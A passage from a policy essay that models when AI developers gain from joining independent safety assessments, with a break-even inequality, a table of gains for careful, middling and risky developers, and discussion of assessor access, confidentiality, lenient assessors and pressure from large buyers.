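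Governments have begun to coordinate too. Nearly 30 countries back the 2026 joint statement calling for independent evaluations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest developers to follow it. At the New York launch of an AI evaluation group, California state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called on nations and developers to create standards committees.

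A single assessment accepted by 30 governments would appeal to a developer. But supporting a statement does not oblige a government to change how it buys, and a small country that was alone in insisting on an assessment might not get the newest model. If all 30 adopted the same purchasing rule and the same list of assessors, a developer would find them much harder to ignore.

### When joining pays

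These pressures can be combined in a simple model. A developer adopts an assessment when

(1 − q)(L + I + S) > F + D + qH

where q is the chance of a seriously bad finding. If the finding is good, the developer gains L from lower legal costs, I from cheaper insurance and S from extra sales. It pays the fees, F, and the cost of delay, D, either way. If the finding is bad, disclosure costs it H, through lost customers, lawsuits and a postponed release.

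The delay can be substantial, judging by how little time assessors get now. NPR reports that SecureBio received four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release, while AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes this to the companies having "all the bargaining power".

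Suppose the 16 extra days cost $2 million each, so D is $32 million, and that F is $3 million, L is $20 million, I is $5 million, S is $75 million and H is $400 million. The developer then breaks even when q is 65/500, or 13%. The table shows what three developers would gain or lose by joining, in millions of dollars, first with these figures and then with one change at a time.

| | Careful (q = 5%) | Middling (q = 15%) | Risky (q = 30%) |
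|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | +40 | −10 | −85 |
| The assessor works alongside the developer's own testers, so there is no delay | +72 | +22 | −53 |
| Large buyers drop any developer that publishes no report, at a cost of $100 million | +140 | +90 | +15 |
| Findings stay confidential, so H is only $40 million | +58 | +44 | +23 |
| The developer picks an assessor that catches 40% of serious problems | +55 | +35 | +5 |

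With the starting figures, only the careful developer joins. The risky developer has the same fees and possible gains, but it expects disclosure to cost it $120 million, compared with $20 million for the careful one. It may still join by mistake if it underestimates its own q. The calculation includes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else only through the developer's legal costs, which leave out most of that harm.

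Giving assessors earlier access is the obvious first step because it brings in the middling developer and burdens nobody much. It isn't enough to bring in the risky developer. Keeping the findings confidential would, but the public would then learn nothing about the company it most needs to know about. A compromise is to give the developer a fixed time to repair a fault before the assessor publishes it, which lowers H without hiding the result permanently.

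A lenient assessor would also attract the risky developer. This is worse than the developer staying out, because the developer would get a clean report 88% of the time. Accreditation and blind tests make lenient assessors harder to find. Without these checks, stronger pressure to be assessed may mostly increase demand for lenient assessments.

Pressure from large buyers is the only change in the table that gets the risky developer to join and still gives the public a full report. If buyers required a good report rather than just a published one, the risky developer would lose $15 million by joining and would stay out, because it would lose the same customers with a bad report as with no report. A buyer that wants information should therefore require publication first and decide afterwards what to do about a bad result.

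Customers could also push developers to publish assessments without a formal rule. Once the careful developers have published reports, customers will think worse of those that haven't. Developers with middling safety will then publish too, to distinguish themselves from the risky ones, for whom having no report becomes almost as damaging as having a bad one. This works only if customers care about catastrophic risk, can see which companies haven't published, and know that those companies have no innocent reason for it. At present the shortage of assessors is a plausible reason, though a registry that listed assessors' availability would make it easy to check.
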